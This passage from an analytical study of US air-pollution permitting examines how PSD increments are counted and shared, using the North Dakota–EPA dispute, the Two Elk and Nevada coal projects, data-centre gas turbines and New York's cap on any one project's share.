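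The model was also too coarse to settle a dispute over 5 micrograms. The department compared its predictions with measurements at two monitoring sites, adjusted some settings to improve the fit, and reported that every prediction was within a factor of two of the measured value, the standard EPA suggests for such tests. A factor of two either side of 12.9 runs from about 6 to 26.

### The choices behind the state's figures

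The state entered each plant at its annual average rate, its total emissions for the year divided by the hours it ran. A plant that emits 400 grams a second on average and 600 on its dirtiest days would go into the model at 400. For a plant older than the baseline date, using the average lowers both the baseline and the current figure. Coal Creek, Coyote and Antelope Valley had no emissions in the baseline, so a lower rate meant they used less increment.

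EPA's draft manual of 1990 had recommended using the highest emission rate of the previous two years for the 24-hour and 3-hour increments. That method assumes that all the plants in a region peak on the same day, which is unlikely. But annual averages leave out the plants' worst days, which these increments are meant to limit. In 2002 the state had also tried a third method, matching each hour's measured emissions with that hour's weather. This includes the high-emission days without assuming that they coincide. It needs hourly records, which seldom exist for the 1970s, but most of the large current plants had them. After a public hearing that May, the state dropped the method and used only averages.

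The state also left the Great Plains Synfuels Plant and the Little Knife gas plant out of the current total because they held variances. Great Plains was the American Natural Gas project of 1977, which had fitted within the ordinary increment. The variance was for a later modification, but the state's lawyers concluded that all of the plant's emissions were exempt.

Oil wells raised the baseline. The state agency that kept the production records doubted those for 1976 and 1977, so the health department estimated production in those years by projecting backwards from 1987 and 1988 figures. The department did find reliable records from the time for the Little Knife field, the largest source among the baseline wells. Nearby wells probably explain why the baselines for the North Unit and Elkhorn Ranch are more than twice the South Unit's. A higher baseline leaves more room for new plants under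 the ceiling, and here the baseline was based partly on production a decade after the baseline years.

### The 2004 agreement and the 2007 proposal

As late as the summer of 2003, EPA argued that the park's air broke the limits and that the region should have no more energy development. In February 2004 it signed a draft agreement that let the state use a new estimating technique. State officials expected the technique to give lower estimates and said more projects could now go ahead, including a coal-fired power plant that a consortium including Basin Electric was considering. David Glatt of the state health department told the Los Angeles Times that the technique better predicted actual sulphur dioxide levels. An organiser for the Dakota Resource Council said the two governments had decided to "cook the books". Glatt said Utah and Nevada were also interested in the technique.

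The state had to give up its method of calculating baseline emissions, which used the average sulphur content of the coal in each mine. The agreement required it to use the sulphur content of the coal that each plant burned during normal operation in the baseline period, as EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration New Source Review* (2007) explains. This prevents a plant's baseline emissions from being overstated because its mine later produced coal with more sulphur.

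In that 2007 document, EPA proposed nationwide rules that adopted several of North Dakota's positions. The rules would let regulators use average rates for the short-term increments and choose among imperfect records by professional judgement. If the two years before the baseline date were not typical of a plant, regulators could use another period, in some cases a later one. They could also leave plants with a federal land manager's variance out of the Class I count.

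EPA illustrated the last change with a Class I area where the 3-hour increment for sulphur dioxide is 25 micrograms. Two plants with variances add 4 each and two without add 10 each, so the total is already 28. Under the proposal, the regulator would count only the 20 from the plants without variances. A new plant could then add 5 without a variance, bringing the actual total to 33. All five plants together would still have to stay below the higher limit of 325, and the land manager could still object if the new plant would harm the park.

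This reversed the advice EPA had given North Dakota in December 2001, when it told the state to correct a Class I violation even if a variance had caused it. EPA now thought the old advice made variances pointless. If one plant used the whole increment and got a variance, the state would have to tighten or revoke its permit at once, since there would be no other plant whose emissions it could cut. That is a real problem, but only where plants with variances are the sole cause of the violation. In EPA's own example, the state could have asked the other two plants for cuts.

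EPA abandoned the proposal in December 2008 and never issued a final rule, so the older definition of actual emissions stayed in the regulations. EPA's guidance index, *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) Increments*, last updated in March 2026, still lists the December 2001 letter, with a warning that a listed document may not reflect the agency's current views. A state that wants to recount its increment therefore has no detailed federal method it must follow.

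### Source A and Source B

North Dakota and EPA disagreed about how to measure actual emissions, but both accepted that actual emissions should be counted. EPA had settled that in 1980, in an example that Stensvaag reproduces. In it, a plant called Source A accepts a limit of 600 tons of sulphur dioxide a year instead of 700. Demand for its product turns out to be weak, and it emits 250 tons in its first year and 300 in each of the next two.

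In April 1985 Source B applies to build nearby and has to include A in its model. The regulator presumes that A emits everything its permit allows, but if B can show otherwise, it may model A at 300 tons, A's average for the previous two years. EPA said it would encourage states to lower a permit limit that proves too high, but it did not require them to. Unless the state lowers the limit, A keeps the right to emit 600 tons.

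Stensvaag supposes that 600 tons would use 16 micrograms of the increment and 300 tons would use 8. The table continues his example under four more assumptions: the annual Class II increment of 20 applies, each newcomer takes all the available increment, every plant ends up emitting half of what its permit allows, and the state does not lower any permit limit.

| Plant | Room it finds | Permitted contribution | Contribution once running |
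|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | | 34 | 17 |

All values are in micrograms per cubic metre at the same point. The regulator has followed the rules throughout, and pollution is still 3 micrograms below the limit. But the three permits together allow 34 micrograms, and a fourth plant could still apply. If the process continued, the permitted total would approach 40. In general, the total approaches the increment divided by the fraction of its permit that each plant uses, so if plants emit half of what their permits allow, it approaches twice the increment.

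If B had been required to count A at 16 micrograms, it would have had room for 4 instead of 12. Counting actual emissions therefore removes much of A's advantage as the incumbent. A keeps its permit but cannot reserve increment it does not use, and B gets the unused part without paying for it. If A later returns to 600 tons, A and B together will add 28 micrograms. A will be within its permit, but the state will have to bring the area back under the limit and may ask both A and B for cuts.

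A plant can protect its share only by using it. In principle, that gives a plant with few orders a reason to keep its emissions up in the two years before a rival applies. The effect is probably small, because running a plant without customers is expensive.

### Is the programme run to maximise growth?

Stensvaag thinks that EPA's treatment of A and B is about as lenient as a counting method could be. He also finds it inconsistent. When EPA decides whether a plant needs a PSD permit at all, it assumes that the plant will emit everything it legally can. When it counts the same plant against the increment, it may assume much less. Stensvaag concludes that EPA has run the increment programme "to maximize industrial growth", and he points to several other practices:

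- In 1988 EPA reviewed a looser emission limit in Indiana. With one plant modelled at the limit in its PSD permit, the 24-hour figure for sulphur dioxide was 98 micrograms, above the increment of 91. EPA noted that the plant's actual rate had been about 8 percent lower, which brought the figure under 91, and proposed to approve the change.
- In a case about the paper company Westvaco, EPA accepted a rough calculation that probably overstated the company's use of the increment. It added that a later applicant could redo the sum with "as sophisticated an approach as would be needed" to show compliance.
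- An applicant may revise its figures if a rival withdraws and frees some increment. It need not revise them if a pending application would use more.
- Wyoming stopped applying the increments to the air over large areas that six coal mines planned to dig up over 30 years. EPA expected violations but approved the change with conditions on monitoring and modelling. In 1990 Congress told EPA to correct any significant overestimate of dust from such mines.

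Under the Westvaco advice, an applicant who dislikes the result may try a better model, but one whose rough calculation shows a pass has no reason to look further. Even if every model were unbiased, stopping at the first favourable result would tend to understate how much of the increment has been used.

Still, Stensvaag calls his conclusions "highly impressionistic", because he drew them from statutes, court cases and Federal Register notices rather than from permit files. Some of the evidence also contradicts them. A new plant has to count its own emissions at the full permitted level, and in North Dakota, EPA argued for years that the increment was exhausted, giving way only in 2004. "Maximise" is too strong a word for an agency that did that, although Stensvaag is right that most of the discretion in the count favours the applicant.

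There is also a good case for counting actual emissions. The court in *Alabama Power* required EPA to base the baseline on actual air quality, and it would be odd to measure increases differently. Permits often allow far more pollution than plants emit. If regulators counted every permit in full, they would turn away new plants because of pollution that may never occur, and a company could shut out rivals by asking for a larger permit than it needed. EPA noted in 2007 that the Western States Air Resources Council (WESTAR), an association of state air agencies, wanted a counting method that discouraged such requests.

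Airlines overbook flights on the same reasoning, and this works because they have a procedure for when every passenger turns up. PSD has only the outline of such a procedure. States must review their increments periodically and correct violations, but the North Dakota Department of Health pointed out in 2003 that EPA had issued no rules for such reviews in the 23 years since *Alabama Power*. The department knew of no earlier proceeding of the kind in any state. Counting A at 300 tons is sensible if someone checks later whether A has gone back to 600, but it seems that for a long time hardly anyone checked.

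### Small additions to a full increment

A new applicant can also get a permit where the model already shows a violation, if its own share is small enough. Under EPA's 1990 draft manual, the applicant identifies each place and time at which the model predicts a violation and calculates how much its plant would add to each one. If the addition is always below the significant impact level, the regulator may conclude that the plant does not "cause or contribute" to the violation and approve it. The state must then deal with the violation separately.

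For a plant within 100 kilometres of a Class I area, the manual put the level at 1 microgram over 24 hours, a fifth of the Class I increment for sulphur dioxide. Coyote's predicted 0.7 micrograms in 1977 was below that level, so by this measure it could have had its permit whatever its place in the queue. EPA proposed formal levels for all three classes of area in 1996, and WESTAR (2005) was still asking it to adopt them.

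According to the manual, an applicant just above the threshold in an area already over its increment must find enough cuts elsewhere to remove the whole violation, including the part that others caused, but an applicant just below the threshold need not find any. A company slightly above the threshold therefore has good reason to trim its plant to get below it. A late applicant with a small project may hardly be affected, even though the increment is used up.

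EPA wrote significant impact levels for PM2.5 into its regulations in 2010, and the Sierra Club challenged them. Under the 2010 text, a plant below the level passed automatically. If earlier plants had used 8.5 of the 9 micrograms in the 24-hour Class II increment, a new plant adding 1 microgram would pass because it was below the level of 1.2, even though it would push the area over the limit. EPA conceded that the text wrongly left regulators no discretion in such cases and asked the D.C. Circuit to send it back. In January 2013, in *Sierra Club v. EPA*, the court struck the provisions down without deciding whether EPA may use significant impact levels at all. It also struck down an exemption from air monitoring for plants with small effects, because Congress had plainly required the monitoring.

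Since then EPA has relied on guidance issued in April 2018 and supplemented in 2024. For PM2.5 over 24 hours, the guidance recommends a level of 1.2 micrograms in Class II areas and 0.27 in Class I areas, where the increment is 2. Regulators need not use these values, and if they do, they must justify them in the record for each permit. A regulator can therefore refuse the newcomer in the example, but small additions can still build up. Eight plants that each add 1.1 micrograms at the same place would add 8.8 in total and nearly fill the Class II increment, and none of them would have had to model the others. Their emissions still count, so the next large applicant would find almost none of the increment left.

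### Room from closures and cleaner plants

Increment also becomes available again when a plant closes or cuts its emissions. EPA calls this *increment expansion*. Stensvaag objects to the term because the statute fixes the size of the increment, and only the gap between the pollution level and its ceiling grows. He accepts that cuts after the baseline date do make room for new plants.

Credit for cuts made before the baseline date is harder to justify, because the air was already cleaner when counting began. Since 1980, EPA has still given credit for such cuts at major sources if they were made after January 6, 1975 and are binding under a federally enforceable limit. EPA's reason was fairness, because without the credit a company that retired old equipment early would do worse than one that waited until counting began.

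Closures made a large difference to North Dakota's count. The state's baseline included two power stations, a refinery and a charcoal briquette plant that had since shut down and had together emitted about 319 grams of sulphur dioxide a second. The two Antelope Valley units, which came last in the 1977 queue, emitted about 389 grams a second in 2000 and 2001. Other plants had also cut their emissions, including the Mandan refinery, where they had roughly halved. Even so, the large plants in the state's inventory emitted about 31 percent more in total than those in the baseline, excluding the oil wells and the two plants with variances. The figures for the park could still fall in places because they depend on distance and wind as well as tonnage.

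The closed plants dated from before the baseline, so they had never used any increment. When such a plant shuts, new plants can add more than the increment's 5 micrograms without pushing pollution above the ceiling. The public keeps the benefit of the closure only until someone applies for that room. EPA similarly predicted in 1988 that cleaner cars would make room for industry's nitrogen dioxide for five to ten years.

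Unless the parties arrange an offset, nobody owns the restored room, and it goes free of charge to the next applicant in the queue. A company therefore gains nothing by closing a plant early unless it plans to build again or has found a buyer. Credit for cutting emissions is also not automatic. In a New York case, EPA refused to assume that every plant had cut its emissions when the state tightened its limit on sulphur in fuel, and asked for proof case by case. For the short-term increments, a closure makes room for a new plant only if the old plant polluted the same places on the same days as the new one would.

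### How hard the limit is

An exhausted increment stops an applicant that proposes a large plant and relies on the standard calculation, but rarely one that can afford to contest the figures. Such a company can show that its neighbours emit less than their permits allow, use a more detailed model, shrink its plant to get under the significant impact level, or wait for another plant to close. Some of these routes correct real errors, and closures and offsets make real room, but others lower the estimate without making the air any cleaner.

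In practice, later applicants can still try to show that there is room in a full increment, but this is hard to prove. North Dakota's dispute with EPA lasted about five years and took repeated rounds of modelling. A state government and a group of power companies could sustain that effort, but a small firm could not have done so alone. Recounting therefore mainly helps later applicants with money or a state's support overcome the advantage of early plants. It also makes the limit less certain for everyone else, including the people the limit protects, because few of them can check which emission rates went into the model.

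Recounting makes little room for later applicants when an earlier permit holder has not yet started operating. A new plant has no record of actual emissions, so the regulator must at first count it as emitting everything its permit allows.

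## Unbuilt plants in Wyoming and Nevada: do applicants race for permits and hold them?

Regulators count unbuilt plants in full, so a company can hold a share of the increment for as long as it keeps its permit, even if it never builds. This may give companies a reason to apply before they are ready and then keep the permit. Two Elk, a coal project in Wyoming, and two coal projects in one Nevada valley are useful test cases because their developers spent years planning plants that never produced power.

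### When it pays to apply early

Suppose companies X and Y each want to build a plant in the same area some years from now, and the increment has room for only one of them. The company that gets the room avoids spending $12 million on extra controls or offsets, which the other has to pay for. Applying before the project is ready costs $4 million, for monitoring and engineering that the company may have to redo. If both apply at the same time, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows what X can expect to gain, in millions of dollars.

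| | Y waits | Y applies early |
|---|---|---|
| X waits | 6 | 0 |
| X applies early | 8 | 2 |

X is $2 million better off applying early, whatever Y does, and the same is true of Y. So both apply early and expect $2 million each, when they could have expected $6 million each if both had waited. The $8 million they have spent between them does not make room for a second plant.

A company gains by applying early if doing so costs less than half of what the share is worth, because if both it and its rival wait, it has an even chance of getting the share anyway. If applying early cost $7 million, both companies would wait.

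The share is worth less if the increment may never run short, or if the company may lose its permit before it builds. Suppose that when a permit lapses, the two companies start again on equal terms. Both then apply early only if:

cost of applying early < ½ × value of the share × chance that the increment runs short × chance of keeping the permit

With the figures above, a company gains by applying early only if the chance that the increment runs short, multiplied by the chance that the company keeps its permit, exceeds two-thirds. If the increment is certain to run short but a company has only a 50 percent chance of keeping its permit, applying early is worth $3 million and costs $4 million, so neither company hurries.

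### The 18-month rule

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a PSD permit becomes invalid if the company does not start construction within 18 months, stops for 18 months or more, or does not finish within a reasonable time. When a permit lapses, its share of the increment becomes available again. The rule discourages racing because a company with no immediate plans to build is less likely to keep its permit.

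However, the regulator may extend the 18 months if the company shows that an extension is justified. The rule does not define "justified", limit the number of extensions, or require the regulator to consider whether another company is waiting for the room. A company can also meet the deadline without any work on site, by signing construction contracts that it cannot cancel without substantial loss. If a project has several phases, the 18 months for each later phase run from the start date approved for that phase, so a company could hold room for a second unit for years before having to start building it.

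Wyoming allows two years instead of 18 months. WyoFile, a local news site, explained that the limit is meant to keep pollution controls up to date, since a two-year-old BACT decision may no longer reflect the best available equipment.

### Two Elk's two permits

North American Power Group, a Colorado developer, proposed the Two Elk power plant in 1996. It would have stood next to the Black Thunder mine in Wyoming's Powder River Basin and generated about 300 megawatts from coal that nearby mines could not sell. By April 2013 the company had built only a storage building and part of the foundation, according to the Associated Press' *Council OK's extension for long-delayed Wyo. plant* (2013).

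Two Elk needed a siting permit and an air permit, and only the air permit affected the increment. The siting permit came from Wyoming's Industrial Siting Council, which considers how large projects affect nearby communities, such as by straining police and other local services. The council granted the permit in 1997 and approved a seventh extension in April 2013, by four votes to two. Some members who voted in favour doubted that the company would ever build the plant, but the majority thought they had no authority to refuse for that reason. The council refused a further extension in August 2015, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Regulators Turn Down Two Elk Permit Extension Request*.

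The Wyoming Department of Environmental Quality granted the plant an air permit in 2001, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Two Elk Energy Park*, and in 2003 issued the version that later caused disputes. That version required the company to start construction by May 29, 2005, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Two Elk Generation Partners, Ltd* (2011). The company poured a foundation for the chimney that year, and a state order accepted that construction had begun, according to a case summary by Midpage (2011).

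In late 2007 the department told the company that its permit had expired, according to Justia's *Sierra Club v. Two Elk Generation Partners, LP* (2011). The two sides settled that November, agreeing that the 2003 permit would stay valid for the time being and that the company would apply to modify it, which would let the department review BACT again. The company applied in July 2010 but left out necessary information, which it still had not supplied in April 2014.

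Bleizeffer (2013), in *Environmental groups ask Wyoming to revoke Two Elk coal-fired power plant permit*, counted six extensions of the plant's air permit. A department spokesman told him that the case was rare and the department had never faced one like it. In 2014 the head of the department's air quality division told WyoFile that he still considered the 2003 permit valid. He relied on the company's quarterly reports and his staff's inspections, and said construction had been active but not continuous. Neighbours said they had seen no construction for years.

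Outsiders found the permit hard to challenge. The Sierra Club sued in federal court in 2009, arguing that the permit was no longer valid. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because the state proceedings had already decided the same issues. A rival company that wanted Two Elk's share of the increment might have faced the same obstacle.

Two Elk therefore kept its air permit for at least eleven years with hardly any construction. In the two-company example, this corresponds to a high chance of keeping the permit. The case shows that the deadline could fail to free an idle share, but it is a single case that the state called rare, so it doesn't show that other companies could expect the same treatment.

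### Whether Two Elk's permit kept anyone out

Holding a permit for an unbuilt plant harms a rival only if the regulator counts that plant's emissions. The Wyoming Supreme Court's *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. Wyoming Department of Environmental Quality* (2010) explains that Wyoming's rules required an applicant's analysis to cover emissions from "all other permits issued in the area". Two Elk's emissions should therefore have counted against later applicants nearby while its permit was valid.

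The court case concerned one such applicant, Basin Electric, which applied in November 2005 to build Dry Fork, a 422-megawatt coal plant near Gillette in the same basin, and got its permit in October 2007. For particles and nitrogen dioxide, Dry Fork's contribution fell below the significant impact levels, so Basin Electric did not have to model other plants. Even if Two Elk's permit took up a large share of those increments, it could not have affected the result.

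For sulphur dioxide, Basin Electric did have to model other sources, and the difficulty was the Class I increment at the Northern Cheyenne Reservation in Montana. The company ran the model with two different emission rates for Colstrip 3 and 4, two large coal units about 15 miles from the reservation:

- At the highest daily rate that the Colstrip units had actually reached in 2004 and 2005, the model predicted no breach of the increment.
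- At the highest rate that their permits allowed, it predicted 47 breaches of the 24-hour increment over three years. Dry Fork contributed nothing to 18 of them and at most 0.0009 micrograms to each of the others, less than a five-thousandth of the increment.

The state treated Dry Fork's contributions as zero, and the court upheld the permit. There is no sign that Two Elk kept Dry Fork out, but it is unclear whether Basin Electric included Two Elk in its model. If it did not, the state failed to apply its own rule to an unbuilt plant. Global Energy Monitor, citing a January 2009 Sierra Club complaint, also reports that two other coal plants had started construction in the county since Two Elk got its original permit.

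At the 2013 siting hearing, council member Jim Miller suggested that other power companies might be trying to plan around whether and when Two Elk would start generating. This was the closest thing to a complaint on behalf of rivals, but Miller was concerned about the supply of electricity, and the Associated Press does not report anyone mentioning the increment.

Lack of money explains the delay better than a plan to keep rivals out. Wagman reports in *Wyoming Coal Power Project Granted Extension* that Two Elk's vice president blamed the delay on the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. In October 2015 the utility PacifiCorp cancelled the plant's grid connection because the developer could not show that it could pay for construction. The project is now cancelled.

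The old permit did have another value. In 2013 EPA was preparing greenhouse gas limits for new power plants that would probably have ruled out Two Elk as designed. The company asked EPA to classify the plant as "transitional", which would have brought some leniency, but environmental groups objected that a plant not under construction should not qualify. This is also an incumbency effect, but it comes from keeping older standards, so a company would have the same reason to apply early and hold its permit even if the increment were unlimited.

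### Two coal plants in Nevada's Steptoe Valley

In the mid-2000s two developers planned coal plants in Steptoe Valley in eastern Nevada. LS Power proposed the 1,590-megawatt White Pine Energy Station. Sierra Pacific, the parent company of the utility Nevada Power, proposed the Ely Energy Center, which would start with 1,500 megawatts of ordinary coal units and later add 1,000 megawatts of coal gasification units. Sierra Pacific was considering two sites, each roughly 16 miles from LS Power's preferred site.

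LS Power applied first. By March 2006 the state was processing its application, while Sierra Pacific planned to apply later that year and had not yet chosen sites for its weather towers. The state issued a draft air permit for White Pine in December 2006.

The two plants would probably have drawn on the same increment. The Nevada Division of Environmental Protection's *Increment Tracking* explains that the state is divided into more than 250 areas, based on water management boundaries, and that increment is counted separately in each. A plant can also use increment in neighbouring areas if its pollution reaches them. Once White Pine had a final permit, Ely's applicant would have had to count White Pine's full permitted emissions.

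There is no evidence that this constrained Ely. In June 2007 EPA sent the Bureau of Land Management, which owned the White Pine site, detailed comments on its draft environmental study (EPA 2007). EPA asked the Bureau to add a discussion of the increments, and wanted Nevada to document which emissions LS Power had counted in its Class I analysis. EPA's other air quality concerns included visibility, acid deposition and mercury, but not competition between the two plants. Sierra Pacific could not have learned from the record then how much increment White Pine would leave.

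Sierra Pacific does not seem to have worried about being second. Nevada's utility regulator had authorised it to spend $300 million to start developing Ely, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Town Fired Up*. If the company had expected White Pine to use up the increment, it would have had good reason to settle that question before spending so much. This is only indirect evidence, since Sierra Pacific may have expected to solve any problem with better controls or a new calculation.

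Developers had proposed five coal plants in Nevada, with a combined capacity of more than 5,400 megawatts. Electricity demand explains these proposals better than a race for the increment does. The draft study cited a forecast that the western United States would need 5,700 megawatts of new coal capacity by 2015, and several developers hoped to supply it. Most of the plants were also in different parts of the state and would mainly have used different increments. One developer, Sempra, had withdrawn its air permit application by March 2006, which a company trying to hold a place in the queue would not do.

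EPA doubted that the West needed so many plants in Nevada. California had also made their power harder to sell. From February 2007, the state barred its utilities from buying electricity from most coal plants unless the plants emitted no more than 1,100 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour.

LS Power still lacked a final air permit for White Pine when the Bureau of Land Management released its final environmental study of the plant, according to the Electricity Forum's *Ely power plant moves closer to construction*. Global Energy Monitor's *White Pine Energy Station* reports that the company postponed the plant in 2009 and turned to a 500-mile transmission line for renewable energy. The Ely Energy Center also generated no power, according to GridInfo's *Summary of Electricity Activity in White Pine County, NV*, which gives no reason. For White Pine at least, weak demand and carbon rules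 are better supported explanations than a shortage of increment.

Water rights in the same valley show more clearly how early claims can tie up a shared resource. Nevada granted White Pine County groundwater rights for power generation in 1983, when total claims on the basin were still below its sustainable yield. By 2007 claims had reached 78,531 acre-feet a year, above the yield of 70,000, although users had pumped only about 6,360 in 2000. The county still had not used its water and risked losing the rights, so using the water became one of the official criteria for choosing a power project. EPA questioned whether this criterion was appropriate. A rule that takes back unused shares can discourage hoarding, but here it also gave the county a reason to support a plant that the region might not need.

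### Gas turbines for data centres

A new wave of applications for gas plants could increase demand for the increments. *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) discusses the growth in these plants mainly as a threat to technology companies' climate goals. Greenhouse gases have no increment, but gas turbines also emit nitrogen oxides and fine particles, which do use increment. Some of the plants are large, such as the 41-turbine plant in Mississippi for which Elon Musk's xAI obtained a permit, according to Power Magazine.

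The best-documented competition is for turbines. *Gas turbine costs to spike 195% from data center boom, report says* (Marshall, 2026) describes a forecast by the research firm Wood Mackenzie that turbines will cost $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, nearly three times the 2019 price. A developer that has secured scarce turbines wants to run them as soon as possible, so it will probably apply for an air permit early whether or not the increment is scarce. Early applications are therefore weak evidence of a race for increment.

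It is not yet established how much increment these plants use or whether any developer has lost room to another. The modelling in individual permit files could show this. An applicant that had to shrink its plant because of a neighbour's permit, or that hurried its application to get ahead of a neighbour, would be good evidence of a contest. For now, a race for increment among data-centre developers is only an inference from the number of projects and the speed of construction.

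Federal policy aims to speed up approvals. The Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026) objects to fast-tracking and to secret negotiations between governments and developers. In May 2026 EPA proposed to redefine when construction begins (EPA, *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*). Under the existing rule, a developer generally cannot lay a turbine's foundations without a PSD permit. If EPA lets developers build more in advance, some may spend heavily before they know whether any increment is left, and regulators may then find it harder to refuse them.

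Developers can also avoid the queue by accepting emission limits that keep a plant below the threshold for a major source, and EPA's page directs them to guidance on this. A January 2026 rule also reduced permit obligations for some temporary and mobile turbines, according to Clark Hill's *EPA's New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026). A developer in a hurry may therefore gain more by staying out of the PSD programme than by applying early. Its emissions would still use increment, leaving less for the next company that needs a PSD permit.

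## New York's limit on any one applicant's share

A deadline for starting construction frees increment only after a company has failed to build. A state can also act before it issues a permit, by limiting how much of the increment one plant may use. New York's Department of Environmental Conservation set such a limit in a policy document called Air Guide-12. Under this policy, no single project should use more than 25 percent of the available annual increment or 75 percent of the available short-term increment without clearance from the Office of the Director.

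The department quoted the policy in September 1983, when deciding applications from the electricity company Consolidated Edison. Stensvaag reproduces the passage but does not report whether the company's project exceeded either limit or how the department applied them. The wording suggests that the limits were defaults officials could waive, but it includes no test for when they should.

It is unclear whether New York still applies the limit. The state's modelling rule, *Modeling analysis methodologies* in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, was last amended in 2021. It lists the increments and requires each applicant to stay within them, but does not limit one project's share. The department could still be using the limit as guidance, as it did in 1983.

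### A quarter of what?

"Available" could mean the whole increment, so that every applicant faces the same limit, or only what earlier plants have left. The table applies both meanings to the annual Class II increment for sulphur dioxide, which is 20 micrograms per cubic metre. It assumes each applicant takes as much as it can without clearance.

| Applicant | Limit at 25% of the whole | Left afterwards | Limit at 25% of what remains | Left afterwards |
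|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 3.75 | 11.25 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 2.81 | 8.44 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 2.11 | 6.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.58 | 4.75 |

If the limit is a quarter of the whole increment, four plants each taking the maximum use it all, and the fifth gets nothing. If the limit is a quarter of what remains, four plants leave 0.75⁴ of the increment, or about 32 percent. Some room is always left, but each applicant gets less than the one before, and the fourth gets only 42 percent of the first one's share. With an increment of 20 micrograms, a plant that needs 4 could go ahead without clearance if it applied first but not if it applied second, even though 15 micrograms would still be unused.

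Usage at the time suggests that "available increment" meant what remained of the increment. *Economic Incentive Approaches to Air Pollution Control* (Smith and Lorang, 1981), a draft EPA report to Congress, described a similar policy called *administrative reservation*, which it defined as a set percentage of the remaining increment. In September 1981, when EPA considered a New York utility's plan to burn coal with more sulphur, it noted that in neighbouring Connecticut "the entire increment for sulfur dioxide is available". That remark makes sense only if the available increment can be smaller than the entire one. Neither example shows what New York's officials meant by the term.

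If the limit depends on what remains, it also depends on how the state counts existing plants. New York lets applicants model those plants at their actual emissions, though for the short-term increments they must use the highest actual rates in normal operation. In the earlier example, Source A had a permit to use 16 of the 20 micrograms but used 8. If the state counts actual emissions, 12 micrograms remain and the next applicant's limit is 3, but if it counts the full permitted amount, 4 remain and the limit is 1.

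The 75 percent limit is much looser. One plant could use 68 of the 91 micrograms in the 24-hour Class II increment for sulphur dioxide. If the limit applies to what remains, a second plant could then use 17, bringing the total to 94 percent of the increment. The annual limit is stricter unless a plant's contribution on its worst day is nearly 14 times its annual average. The difference may be justified because two plants' worst days seldom affect the same place on the same date, so one plant's large short-term share does less to keep others out.

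### What the limit does to the queue

In the earlier example, companies A, B and C share an annual increment of 20 micrograms. With no limit on any one company's share, the last to apply has to make all the cuts. A limit changes how much a company gains by applying early.

If New York's limit is a quarter of the whole increment, and nobody gets clearance, each company must cut its contribution to 5 micrograms:

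| Plant | Adds with BACT (micrograms) | Cut needed | Cost of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | $4 million |
| B | 8 | 3 | $6 million |
| C | 7 | 2 | $10 million |

These costs are the same in any order, so none of the three gains by hurrying. The incumbency effect and the race effect disappear as long as the companies expect no more than four plants. If they expect a fifth, they have a reason to race for the first four places. If the limit is instead a quarter of what remains, each place in the queue is worth more than the one after it, so the companies have some incentive to hurry even with three plants.

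Under the limit, the three companies together spend $20 million. Without it, they would spend the same amount if C applied last, but only $4 million if A applied last. The limit therefore raises their costs by as much as $16 million and leaves 5 micrograms for a fourth plant.

### The power to refuse or shrink a plant

A state that wants to hold back increment can rely on the legislative history mentioned earlier to refuse or shrink a plant that would otherwise qualify. That history covers a plant whose share "would effectively prevent growth" after it is completed, and describes the choice as "strictly a State and local decision". EPA also concluded that a state may reject a plant because of its effects on the community's character.

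A state may therefore keep a reserve, but neither Congress nor EPA has required one. If a state does nothing, EPA's default of first-come, first-served applies, and the state has no reserve.

Vermont has kept this discretion without fixing a percentage. Under the Vermont Agency of Natural Resources' *Major Stationary Sources and Major Modifications* (2021), an applicant must first show that its plant fits within the remaining increment. The state then allocates "the appropriate portions" by procedures that the agency's secretary sets, which may involve local or regional bodies in the decision. Officials can therefore weigh a plant's usefulness, but a company cannot work out in advance how much of the increment it may take. Under New York's policy, a company could work this out if it knew what "available" meant.

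### Plants that took nearly everything

New York's caution was unusual. Besides the change that EPA approved in 1981, which was projected to take 96 percent of the 24-hour increment for sulphur dioxide, Stensvaag lists two projects that were expected to take 85 percent or more of a short-term increment for the same pollutant:

- In 1989 the Department of Energy proposed to find that a project would have no significant environmental impact, although it was projected to take 85 percent.
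- In 1994 a Department of Energy environmental study indicated that a facility near Denali, in Alaska, would take 88 percent.

Under New York's limit, all three plants would have needed clearance or a smaller contribution. Without clearance, the 1981 plant would have had to cut its contribution by 22 percent, the Alaska facility by 15 percent and the 1989 project by 12 percent. These cuts are substantial but not obviously prohibitive, and each plant would still have held three-quarters of the increment.

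These cases show that federal agencies saw no general objection to one project taking nearly all of an increment. They do not establish Stensvaag's stronger claim that states and EPA have freely given almost the whole increment to the first applicant, because the 1981 case concerned a change to a state plan and the other two figures come from environmental reviews, which do not grant air permits.

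Rhode Island has a different safeguard for changes to its state plan, such as looser emission limits. The Rhode Island Code of Regulations' *Major Source Permits* requires a source that gains increment this way to start construction, or start emitting at the higher rate, within 18 months of final approval. A source that misses the deadline must redo its modelling before it goes ahead, counting the changes other plants have made in the meantime. The state may revoke the change if not enough increment remains. A source can still take a large share, but it may lose that share if it waits too long to use it.

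### EPA's objections in 1981

Smith and Lorang wrote that administrative reservation would not increase efficiency and that industry would probably oppose it. They also thought the problem it addressed was unimportant in practice, because plants that use a large percentage of the increment usually do so only in a small area.

The efficiency objection is correct. In the example, the limit makes C spend $10 million to cut 2 micrograms that A could have cut for $2 million. A reserve changes who gets the increment without directing cuts to the plants that can make them most cheaply. Companies could correct this by trading, but Smith and Lorang noted that increment was not easy to trade.

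The objection about area depends on where the increment is scarce. The percentages in Stensvaag's cases describe the point where pollution is worst. A plant that adds 87 micrograms at one spot may add very little some miles away, where another company could build. New York's limit would restrict that plant because of its effect at one spot, even if the rest of the area had plenty of room. But if later companies must build close by, for instance beside the same coal mine, the limit protects them.

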